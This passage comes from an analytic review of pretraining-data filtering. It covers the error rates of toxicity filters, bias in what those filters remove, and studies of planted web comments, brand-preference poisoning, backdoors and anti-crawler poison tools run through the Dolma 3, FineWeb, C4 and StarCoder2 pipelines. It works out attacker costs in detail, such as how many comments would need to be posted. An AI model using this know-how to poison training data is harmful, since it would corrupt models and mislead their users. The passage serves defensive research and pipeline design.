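The best figures on false positives come from a second test, which used 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools. Of these, 522 were toxic. The test added Llama Guard 3, a language model built to screen content, and HarmFormer, a small classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained on 253,000 pages labelled by their GPT-4 Omni judge. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and counts.

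| Filter | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 45% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, standard settings | 19% | 29% |
| HarmFormer | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Omni judge | 9% | 16% |

Perspective missed far more toxic text than the other filters here and raised far fewer false alarms, the reverse of its pattern on HateCheck. The two tests used different texts and different Perspective scores, so neither gives a general error rate for the service. A developer can also move the cut-off to reduce one kind of error, but this tends to increase the other.

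The judge's false-positive rate on ordinary pages must be much lower than the 16% measured on the moderation set, which would be far too high for filtering a whole crawl. When Mendu and colleagues ran the judge on a million pages from C4, it flagged only 2.1% of them. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate was only slightly above 2%. The harmless texts in the moderation set are evidently much harder to classify than a typical web page.

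HarmFormer is a small classifier distilled from the judge model. On a separate test set labelled by the judge, it missed 19% of the pages labelled toxic, and 56% of those in the hate and violence category. The judge also misses some toxic pages, and this test doesn't count them. Testing a distilled classifier only against its teacher model's labels will therefore make it look better than it is.

Mendu and colleagues also ran the judge on a million pages each from raw Common Crawl and FineWeb. It classified 4.1% of the raw pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages as toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4. C4's word list seems to have worked mainly against pornography. Toxic sexual pages fell from 2.2% of the raw crawl to 0.5% of C4, while toxic pages in the hate and violence category made up 0.2% of the crawl and 0.3% of C4. These are shares of the pages that remain, so a category can grow simply because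 other filters removed shopping pages, but there is no sign in these figures that the list reduced hate. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) likewise notes that toxic text remains in datasets already filtered by web address and word list. It proposes that every dataset carry a safety report card showing the spread of safety scores and the frequency of each kind of harmful content per million tokens.

### What the filters remove, and whom

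Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined which people's names filters remove from a dataset along with the toxic text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. They applied two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers, and counted the mentions each filter would remove.

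C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from what the study calls post-colonial backgrounds, a group that includes African Americans, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The classifier used for the first version of Dolma removed fewer mentions overall, but it removed mentions of women at more than twice the rate of mentions of men. Perspective, with a strict cut-off of 0.8, removed about 0.1% of mentions of any group.

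The evidence is more mixed on origin than on gender. C4's list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Westerners of the same gender. The other list, a collection of hate terms, did the opposite, removing 0.9% of mentions of post-colonial women and 0.5% of mentions of Western women. One of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to", which helps explain why a match on that list is weak evidence of hate.

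Some of the lost mentions are not mistakes. Among Western women, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, and a developer may well want those pages gone. Stranisci and Hardmeier point out that such removals still change which women appear in a model's training data. Their method covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and it counts text about a group rather than text by its members.

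Filters can wrongly remove text by minorities because they misclassify reclaimed words, dialect and idiom. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists all three as sources of error and warns that filtering can remove too much of minority language varieties. This loss hardly changes the overall false-positive rate. Suppose a small community's forum has 1,000 pages, and 400 of them use a reclaimed word. If a classifier misclassified those pages as often as Perspective misclassified reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, it would remove about 286 of them, more than a quarter of the forum. In a dataset of 10 million pages, that would add less than 0.003 percentage points to the false-positive rate. A team can see the loss only if it measures false positives separately on text from the groups most likely to be affected.

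The filters also flagged mostly different sentences. Across the samples, the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check, a tool used for an older dataset called The Pile, flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier did, so running both filters would remove many more sentences than running either alone. Nobody labelled these sentences by hand, so the study doesn't show which filter was right or measure either one's miss rate or false-positive rate.

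Quality classifiers were no substitute for a toxicity filter, because they kept sentences flagged as harmful at a higher rate than sentences overall. A classifier trained to prefer text like Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged. One trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Dolma 3 uses different reference examples, so these rates may not apply to it, but the results provide no evidence that a pipeline's quality classifier will remove abuse.

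### Languages other than English

All of these error rates are for English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends functional testing to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Native speakers wrote the 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The set leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases, so a detector could pass every test in Hindi or Arabic without being checked for one of the worst failures found in English.

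Translating an English word list or policy carries similar risks. The 2026 survey reports that language-model judges generalise well but give poorly calibrated scores, and that their verdicts fit some cultures badly. If the scores mean different things in different languages, a single cut-off will be stricter in one language than in another. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page recommending head massages, which is harmless in most places but may offend readers in cultures that hold the head sacred. A team therefore needs seeds and counterparts written by native speakers, and a separate miss rate and false-positive rate for each language.

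### A word list followed by a classifier

Developers can combine a filter that uses little compute with a more careful one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind, built to remove technical biology text that could serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The pipeline targeted dangerous knowledge rather than toxic text, but it is well documented, and the researchers trained models on the filtered data.

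The filter first checks every document against a word list. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, stay in the dataset. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then scores the rest and removes those above a cut-off. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The classifier's cut-off greatly affects how much text is removed. The word list alone would have removed 9.4% of a smaller set of documents selected for the last part of training. With the classifier, the figure fell to 5.0% at a very low cut-off of about 0.01 and to 2.0% at 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues preferred the lower cut-off because they would rather lose good documents than keep bad ones.

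They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on the target knowledge. The model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7%, compared with 29.9% after the word list alone and 30.5% after both stages. On general benchmarks, the same three models averaged 56.1%, 55.5% and 57.4%. Adding the second stage therefore reduced protection by 0.6 points and raised general ability by nearly two points, although differences this small could be due to chance. The models trained on strictly filtered data also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

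In the two-stage design, the classifier receives only the text that the word list passes on, so it can correct the list's false positives but not its misses. This limit matters more for abuse than for biology, because papers on dangerous pathogens nearly always use specialised terms, while an insult can be implied in ordinary words. The comment about counting the spoons, for example, contains no specialised terms, so it would never reach the classifier. To catch implied insults, a team would have to run the classifier on everything or replace the word list with a different first stage.

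### Whether a cleaner dataset makes a less toxic model

The usual argument for strict filtering is that models reproduce their training data. Mendu and colleagues found that six models, given the opening of a toxic web passage, continued it with toxic text 76% of the time. This shows how readily models reproduce such material, but the researchers didn't train any models on filtered data, so they didn't test whether filtering would stop it.

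Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models on different amounts of toxic text, and they argue for keeping some of it in training data. They propose that a model trained on plenty of abusive text forms a clearer internal representation of abuse, so developers can then suppress it more precisely. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

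After training, they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxic text and pushes the activity the opposite way as the model generates text. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for models trained on the clean data and on the mix with 10% from 4chan. The scores come from ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

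| Treatment after training | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the added toxic text made the model more toxic. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering noticeably reduced it, more so in the model trained partly on 4chan. When the share from 4chan rose above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered model trained only on C4.

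Li and colleagues showed that a known quantity of toxic text can help when the developer also controls what happens after training, which is a narrower claim than their title makes. If a company releases the model's weights, a user can switch off the steering, which leaves the model with the score of 49.5. The models were small, and the researchers say that each developer would have to find the right proportion of toxic text. Perspective did the scoring, so "less toxic" means only that Perspective flagged less, and Perspective missed about half of the toxic web pages in the test by Mendu and colleagues.

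The result also gives little evidence about the last few percent of toxic pages. Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxic text, but the GPT-4 Omni judge classified 2.1% of it as toxic. They didn't compare C4 with a cleaner version, so these models can't show whether removing that 2.1% would help or hurt. The result doesn't apply to illegal images, which a developer isn't allowed to keep whatever their effect on a model.

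O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for why the two sets of results differ. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can pick up or reproduce without any particular fact, so removing toxic examples has less effect. They tested this on filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The explanation fits the evidence so far.

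The size of the effect matters to a red team as well as its direction. Raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 10% moved the untreated model's score by about eight points, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to install a backdoor. The two outcomes aren't directly comparable, but a team has good reason to accept a much lower miss rate for poisoned records than for ordinary abuse. It can then make the toxicity filter less strict and lose fewer harmless pages.

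A developer can also label toxic text and leave it in the dataset. Li and colleagues tested two older methods that attach toxicity labels to the training text and then prompt the finished model for non-toxic writing. These methods lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4, for the untreated model trained on C4, to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second set of prompts, chosen because they tend to draw toxic replies, the scores were 28.3 and 30.1, barely below the untreated model's 31.2. Labelling keeps pages that a filter would wrongly delete, but a wrong label still teaches the model that a reclaimed word is abuse.

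## Planted web comments followed through the Dolma 3 pipeline

A toxicity filter would pass the tree-wash comment, but the comment gets into a training set only if the crawler visits the page, the extraction tool keeps the comments, and the page passes filters built for other purposes.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2, estimates how likely planted web comments are to get through the Dolma 3 pipeline. Earlier experiments did not test this. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) put false claims directly into the training data. They argued that such claims would probably bypass most filters, but they did not run any filters to check.

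Propagandists already have a motive to plant comments in training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found content from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in Common Crawl and concluded that the network almost certainly exists to influence language models' answers. The network publishes on its own sites, but an attacker can also use the comment sections of sites run by other people.

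### A test that posted nothing on live sites

To test their method, HALFLIFE, Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and searched the HTML for signs of comment software. Working offline, they replaced the existing comments with short question-and-answer texts that averaged 37.5 words. They then extracted the plain text with Resiliparse, the tool Dolma 3 uses, and ran it through the Dolma 3 filters. The planted texts are the seeded records, and the original comments are the clean counterparts.

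The researchers simulated the comments because posting on live sites would have shown false claims to real readers and might have put those claims into other people's training data. To check that the simulation was realistic, they installed WordPress, the most common comment software in their data, on their own machines and posted comments there. The comments appeared in both the HTML and the extracted text.

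### From 186,600 pages to 250 documents

HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities, each measured on the pages that passed the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the published figures for each stage multiply to 0.13%. The 5.5% for the filters is the product of three rates, one each for the rules, the English filter and the quality classifier.

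An attacker can estimate how many pages they need by dividing the number of documents they want in the training set by 0.13%. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. Getting that many into the training set would take about 186,600 pages. The table traces these pages through the pipeline.

| Step | Share that continues | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries a page | | 186,600 |
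| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,340 |
| Planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 4,560 |
| Page passes the rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

The attack is easier than the first row suggests, because about 180,000 of those attempts are visits to pages with no comment section, where the attacker posts nothing and loses very little time. The attacker has to post about 6,300 comments. Allowing for a lower inclusion rate than they measured, Graf and colleagues estimate that the attack would require 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

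### What the filters reacted to

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of their counterparts with the original comments. They would have removed nearly all of these pages even without the planted comments, so the removals don't count as detections.

Graf and colleagues say the planted text had no significant effect on survival, but they report no statistical test. If all of the roughly 6,200 comment pages in their sample were tested, about 4,400 reached the filters, and a 1.7-point gap among that many pages is probably not due to chance. The planted text may have made some pages too short or too repetitive to pass. Even so, pages with planted comments survived about three quarters as often as those with real ones, which is very weak protection.

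The filters score whole pages, so a comment of 37 words has little influence on the result. A simulation of an adaptive attacker supports this. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, wrote comments with false claims and used the filter results to revise them over several rounds, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. In one published example, the comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page's quality score was still about 300 times the cut-off.

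The choice of page matters more. The 40.4% that passed the English filter is close to the 40% of all Common Crawl documents that met the same threshold in *FineWeb2*, so the filter probably removed pages because the rest of the page was in another language. If so, an attacker who posted only on English sites would avoid most of that loss and need about 2,600 comments instead of 6,300.

The share of pages that each stage removed is less certain than the share they removed together. The English filter removed six in ten of the comment pages that reached it, but only about one in nine of the documents that reached it in the full Dolma 3 run, according to figures from Ettinger and colleagues. Together, the rules and the English filter kept 11.6% of the comment pages, not far from the 15% of all web documents they kept in the full run.

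### Why advertisements failed

An attacker can also put text on pages they don't own by buying advertising space. Graf and colleagues found that this route fails at the second factor in the formula, because the ad text never reaches the extracted page.

Ad networks usually fill a slot by running a script after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the HTML before any script runs. The researchers examined 1,056,481 ad slots on 330,567 archived pages. Almost 93% were empty placeholders, most of the rest were fragments they couldn't classify, and none held a text advertisement.

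Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Three quarters of the slots now held a frame from another site, whose content browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but a manual check found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

The result covers only advertisements sold through automated exchanges. The researchers left out sponsored articles and banners that publishers place themselves, because the publishers control those. Some of that text may well reach a training set, but an attacker would need each publisher's cooperation.

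### Rewriting as an accidental filter

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. The Dolma 3 web pipeline has no such step, but Graf and colleagues tested how rephrasing would affect several kinds of poison. For each kind, they took 257 to 310 planted pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

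| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a word-for-word repeat of the question | The repeat | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

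Paraphrasing text removes odd strings but keeps the meaning, so it could be a useful defence against backdoors that depend on an unnatural trigger. However, most of the harmful answers remain as ordinary toxic text.

It does much less against planted claims. It keeps two thirds of them, which lowers the inclusion rate from 0.13% to about 0.09% and raises the number of pages an attacker needs from 186,600 to about 286,000. It may also make the claims harder to find later. The question-and-answer format survived on only 34.3% of the pages, so about half of the surviving claims had lost the layout that might have helped identify them.

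GPT-4.1 judged whether the claims were still present in the text. The researchers did not measure how many true claims survive the same treatment, but the model doing the paraphrasing had no instructions to check facts, so there is no reason to expect it removed false claims more often than true ones.

### What the planted text did to models

A document in the training set is harmful only if the model learns from it. To measure whether models learn from planted text, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in text that favoured one brand over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

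For each pair of brands, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. The test compares the probability a model gives to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it gives to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and the unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%. Scores in the table are percentage-point rises over an unpoisoned model of the same size. "After tuning" means after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example answers), and none of those answers contained poison.

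| Parameters | 0.001%, before tuning | 0.01%, before | 0.1%, before | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.01%, after | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

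Before tuning, the planted text shifted every model, and the shift seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the data. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about eleven times as much text as the smallest one. When poison made up 0.001% of its data, it trained on about 280,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 11.1 points. The smallest model, at 0.01%, trained on about 260,000 and shifted by 9.5 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 17.6 and 18.6 points, respectively. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding for backdoors, although the comparison uses only three pairs of brands.

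The figure of 250 does not apply so easily to planted comments. The documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model averaged nearly 1,700 tokens each, whereas a planted comment of 37.5 words has about 50. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, roughly half the smallest dose in the table, which moved the smallest model by three points. The 11.2-point shift in the largest model took about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many through, compared with 6,300 to get 250 through. If the share of the data does matter, an attacker would have to post about 30 million comments to reach 0.001% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Dolma 3 mix.

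Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, the largest kept 14%, and the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%. After tuning, a higher poison rate no longer meant a larger shift in the two largest models. With 20 test items for each pair of brands, differences of one to three points are hard to tell from chance.

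These figures also come from text laid out as a chat transcript with speaker labels, a format that a simple rule could catch. The researchers repeated the runs at the highest dose, 0.1%, with unlabeled plain text, the format most like a real comment. Before tuning, the plain text worked nearly as well, raising scores by 17 to 20 points. After the two largest models were tuned into finished chatbots, it had no visible effect. Scores were 0.1 points above the unpoisoned model's at 709 million parameters and 0.3 points below at 1.3 billion.

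Still larger models may not be safe. Zhang and colleagues also planted false comparisons, at a rate of 0.1%, in the training data of models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They could still measure the bias after fine-tuning the models on example answers and training them further on preferred ones, and it showed no clear pattern by model size. They used chat-style text throughout, trained every size on 100 billion tokens and used different fine-tuning data. Any of these differences could explain why the two experiments disagree, and neither experiment isolates their effects.

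### Weak points in the 0.13% estimate

The first factor counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If the same share holds in the main sample, the inclusion rate for an attacker without accounts falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough open ones. The attacker would still have to post about 6,300 comments, provided open pages pass the filters as often as the others.

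Moderation would raise that number, because the simulation assumes that every comment appears and is still there when the crawler arrives. The researchers acknowledge that sites may have bot protections that don't show in the HTML. If those protections and human moderators removed nine comments in ten, the attacker would need to post 63,000.

Duplicate removal is also largely untested. Graf and colleagues' deduplication step made no difference, but their pages came from a single snapshot. The full Dolma 3 run compared documents from 104 snapshots and removed 75% of those that had passed the earlier filters. If the crawler saved a page five times with the same planted comment, the page would usually count only once.

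All the filter rates come from one pipeline. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb with a different extraction tool, Trafilatura, so the 71.9% figure may not apply to FineWeb. Common Crawl is a stand-in for AI companies' own crawlers, which may visit other sites, return more often, or run scripts and so pick up comments that load late. Nothing published shows whether the rate for a commercial model is higher or lower.

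The paper's comparison with Wikipedia uses percentages of two different totals. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished pool, as the document counts from Ettinger and colleagues show, but 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach that pool. Among the 15% of pages that pass the rules, the comments would make up about 0.9%. That is an upper limit, because the attacker would have to fill every comment section in the crawl, which at 3.4% of 252.6 billion documents means more than eight billion pages.

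### Three proposed repairs, none of them tested

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline but report no tests of them, so it is not known how the changes would affect planted comments or how much good text they would remove.

One check is to compare Common Crawl's snapshots of the same page over time and treat comments that appear between crawls as riskier. But new comments are normal on any active site, so the check would raise many false alarms, and it wouldn't work for pages that appear in only one snapshot. The comparison would also have to run before Dolma 3 removes near-duplicates, because that step keeps only the latest version, which is the most likely to contain a newly planted comment.

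Provenance-aware filtering would flag or reduce the weight of pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers would have to record whether a page allows this before text extraction, because the plain text no longer shows what kind of form the page had. The penalty applies to the whole page, so the filter would also penalize the pruning article because of the comment box beneath it. The filter would also miss attackers who register accounts.

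Comment-aware extraction is the most direct of the three. The pipeline would drop comments while the HTML still separates them from the article, or send them through stricter filters. Dropping them loses some useful text. *SWEb* (2024) describes a web dataset for the Scandinavian languages that deliberately includes reader comments on blogs and articles. Separate filtering would keep more, but the filter would still have to detect false claims in ordinary prose.

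A first trial could use existing tools. According to its documentation, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* has a setting that treats comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura has an option to extract comments along with the main text. A team could rerun the same planted pages with comments excluded and measure how far the 71.9% falls. If the extractor still let through one planted comment in fourteen, the attacker would need about ten times as many posts. The team should also measure how much ordinary text is lost, including any articles that the extractor mistakes for comments.

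## Deliberately faulty text and code run through four public pipelines

A page with a planted comment is mostly genuine text, and the filters in Dolma 3 mostly scored that genuine part. Some website owners serve AI crawlers whole pages of nonsense, or fluent text and code with planted errors. Filters might catch these pages more often, since no genuine text surrounds the faults. Yage Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested this in *Anti-AI in the Wild*.

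The researchers ran the output of three tools through rebuilt versions of four public pipelines. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline (the DCLM project's filtered dataset) prepare web text. StarCoder2 prepares source code for a family of models that write programs.

### Three tools aimed at AI crawlers

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates a new text or program for every request. Website owners who use it set up their servers to recognise AI crawlers and send them its output. Most of the text looks like technical documentation, and the code is in many programming languages. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project's website calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species". It also repeated a source's claim to The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

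Nepenthes is a tarpit, a trap that keeps a crawler busy with an endless maze of pages. Its developer, who goes by Aaron, began planning it after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. Each page has dozens of links back into the maze, and the server deliberately sends the pages slowly. The owner can fill them with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in a sample text. The resulting text makes no sense as a whole, though short stretches look plausible. The developer hopes it will speed up "model collapse", a decline in models trained on machine-made text, according to his description of Nepenthes quoted by OSnews.

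Iocaine's developer modelled the first version on Nepenthes but put the trap in a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of a website and decides what each visitor gets. It sends crawlers generated pages and everyone else the normal site. The documentation for that version describes Iocaine as "purely about generating garbage", but the current documentation puts reducing the load on the website first.

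The tarpits therefore serve a purpose, wasting crawlers' time, even if all their pages are deleted before training. When the CISPA researchers crawled a local copy of Iocaine, each request turned up more than four new addresses, and 5,053 were still queued when they stopped after 1,500 requests. Poison Fountain, by contrast, achieves its aim only if its material gets into the data and a model learns from it.

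### The samples and the hand audit

In August 2026 the researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain. They sent 968 to the text filters and 1,003 to the code filters, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They also generated 2,000 pages with Iocaine and 4,000 with Nepenthes, half of them from a Markov chain built on old books and half from one built on web text.

For comparison, they used 1,904 unfiltered records from Common Crawl and 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They added 2,000 documents each from FineWeb and The Stack, a finished code dataset. FineWeb documents have already passed FineWeb's filters, so a high survival rate for them partly reflects that earlier filtering.

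The documents in all of these sets differ from the faulty ones in subject, language and layout as well as in correctness, and any of those could cause a difference in survival. The researchers partly addressed this by adding 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation of similar length from seven open-source projects.

To find out how much of Poison Fountain's output is actually wrong, three of the researchers read 322 documents and looked for four kinds of defect:

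- a reference to an API that doesn't exist (an API is the set of named functions that a piece of software offers to other programs)
- misuse of a real API
- a false factual claim
- broken logic

Three readers found at least one defect in 219 documents, or 68.0%. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text. In one sports report, the Kansas City Royals play the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. In one program, two branches are swapped, so the program writes an empty value when it has something to store. The readers agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

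The readers found no defect in nearly a third of the output, so a surviving document is not always faulty. Real programs also contain broken logic, but the researchers didn't audit any genuine files, so the study gives no figure for how many would fail the same four criteria.

### Faulty code passes about as often as real code

StarCoder2's pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, 95.0% of the raw GitHub files and 95.3% of the files from The Stack. With samples of this size, the 1.4-point gap between the faulty code and the GitHub files could easily be due to chance.

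The audit supports the same interpretation. StarCoder2's pipeline hardly changed the proportion of defective programs among those audited, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after.

Somewhat stricter automatic checks wouldn't have helped much. A parser, which tests whether a file obeys its programming language's grammar, accepted 99.7% of the Poison Fountain code. Another common check looks for unresolved imports, where a program tries to load a component that the check can't find. These appeared in 3.0% of the faulty programs and 10.0% of the files from The Stack, so a filter that rejected them would remove real code at about three times the rate. Among Python programs that use the standard library, 3.4% of the Poison Fountain files and 3.8% of the files from The Stack referred to a name that doesn't exist in that library.

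The 93.6% chance of survival applies to faulty code that is already in a public repository. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, but Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers, so somebody has to copy that code into a repository. A tool called Slopinator already packages such code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub. The researchers didn't use it because that would have meant publishing faulty code, and they didn't measure how much had arrived this way.

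### Why the low figures for text are not detections

The text pipelines removed far more. The table gives the share of each set that survived.

| Set of documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents from FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
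| Nepenthes, built on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, built on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

In the first row, FineWeb removed 87% of the faulty text and DCLM-baseline removed nearly all of it, but these rates are not evidence that the pipelines detected the faults. The researchers traced 97.2% of the removals to one of the Gopher rules, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. Technical documentation often fails this rule because it is full of numbers and symbols. The rule removed genuine documentation even more often, and FineWeb kept only 0.3% of it. C4, which has no Gopher rules, kept about half of the faulty text and half of the genuine documentation.

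So these removals don't count as detections, even though the documents aren't exact pairs. FineWeb was removing a type of document.

Poison Fountain's choice of genre therefore explains most of FineWeb's apparent success. In a sample of 50 Poison Fountain texts, 41 were documentation and seven were news. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the documentation and 13.0% of the whole set. If the sample is typical, FineWeb kept about 65% of the texts that weren't documentation, though this estimate is rough because the sample is small. If the service wrote mainly news, FineWeb would lose the accidental protection it gets from the Gopher rule.

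The hand audit allows a more direct comparison because the defective and sound documents come from the same source. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 audited texts, made up of 23 defective texts (21% of the defective ones) and 4 others (8% of the rest). The numbers are small and the gap may be chance, but there is no sign here that FineWeb's filters keep correct text more often than defective text.

The raw crawl is also an imperfect baseline, because only 28.1% of it was in English. Among the pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. C4 therefore kept a slightly larger share of the faulty text than of ordinary English web pages. DCLM-baseline kept so little overall, including only 1.2% of the documents from FineWeb, that its 0.1% rate for the faulty text is almost no evidence of how it handles faults.

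### Nonsense in a well-formed page

The pipelines removed most of the tarpit pages, again for reasons that had little to do with whether the text made sense. Iocaine's pages have titles, links and metadata but no article, and FineWeb's extraction tool found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 of them. Nepenthes pages do contain paragraphs, and nearly all the pages passed the Gopher rules because the Markov chain copies the word patterns of real prose. FineWeb then removed most of them with a quality rule, C4 with its rule on closing punctuation, and DCLM-baseline with its quality classifier.

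Pages from one tarpit, which a blogger had built for his own website, passed the filters much more often. These pages were also Markov text, but FineWeb kept 69.1% of the 55 distinct pages the researchers recovered from Common Crawl, and C4 kept 63.6%.

To find out why, the researchers copied the layout of that site, filled it with their own Markov text, and changed one feature of the layout at a time. The FineWeb pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages with the original layout, a higher rate than for documents from the FineWeb dataset itself. Changing only the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut the share kept to 16.4%, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions.

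Each pipeline reacted to different features. One change removed every page under FineWeb but didn't affect C4's survival rate, because C4 doesn't use the relevant rule. Adding links lowered survival under C4 from 49.2% to 28.6% but made no difference under FineWeb, whose extraction tool discards a list of links as navigation.

C4's 49.2% for the original layout is due to its list of bad words, which rejected about half the pages because the researchers had built their Markov chain on nineteenth-century scientific prose about sexual selection in animals. DCLM-baseline's classifier rejected all the pages in the original layout. It may have done so because the text was nonsense, or only because it gives Victorian scientific prose low scores. Running the genuine book through the same layout would distinguish between the two explanations.

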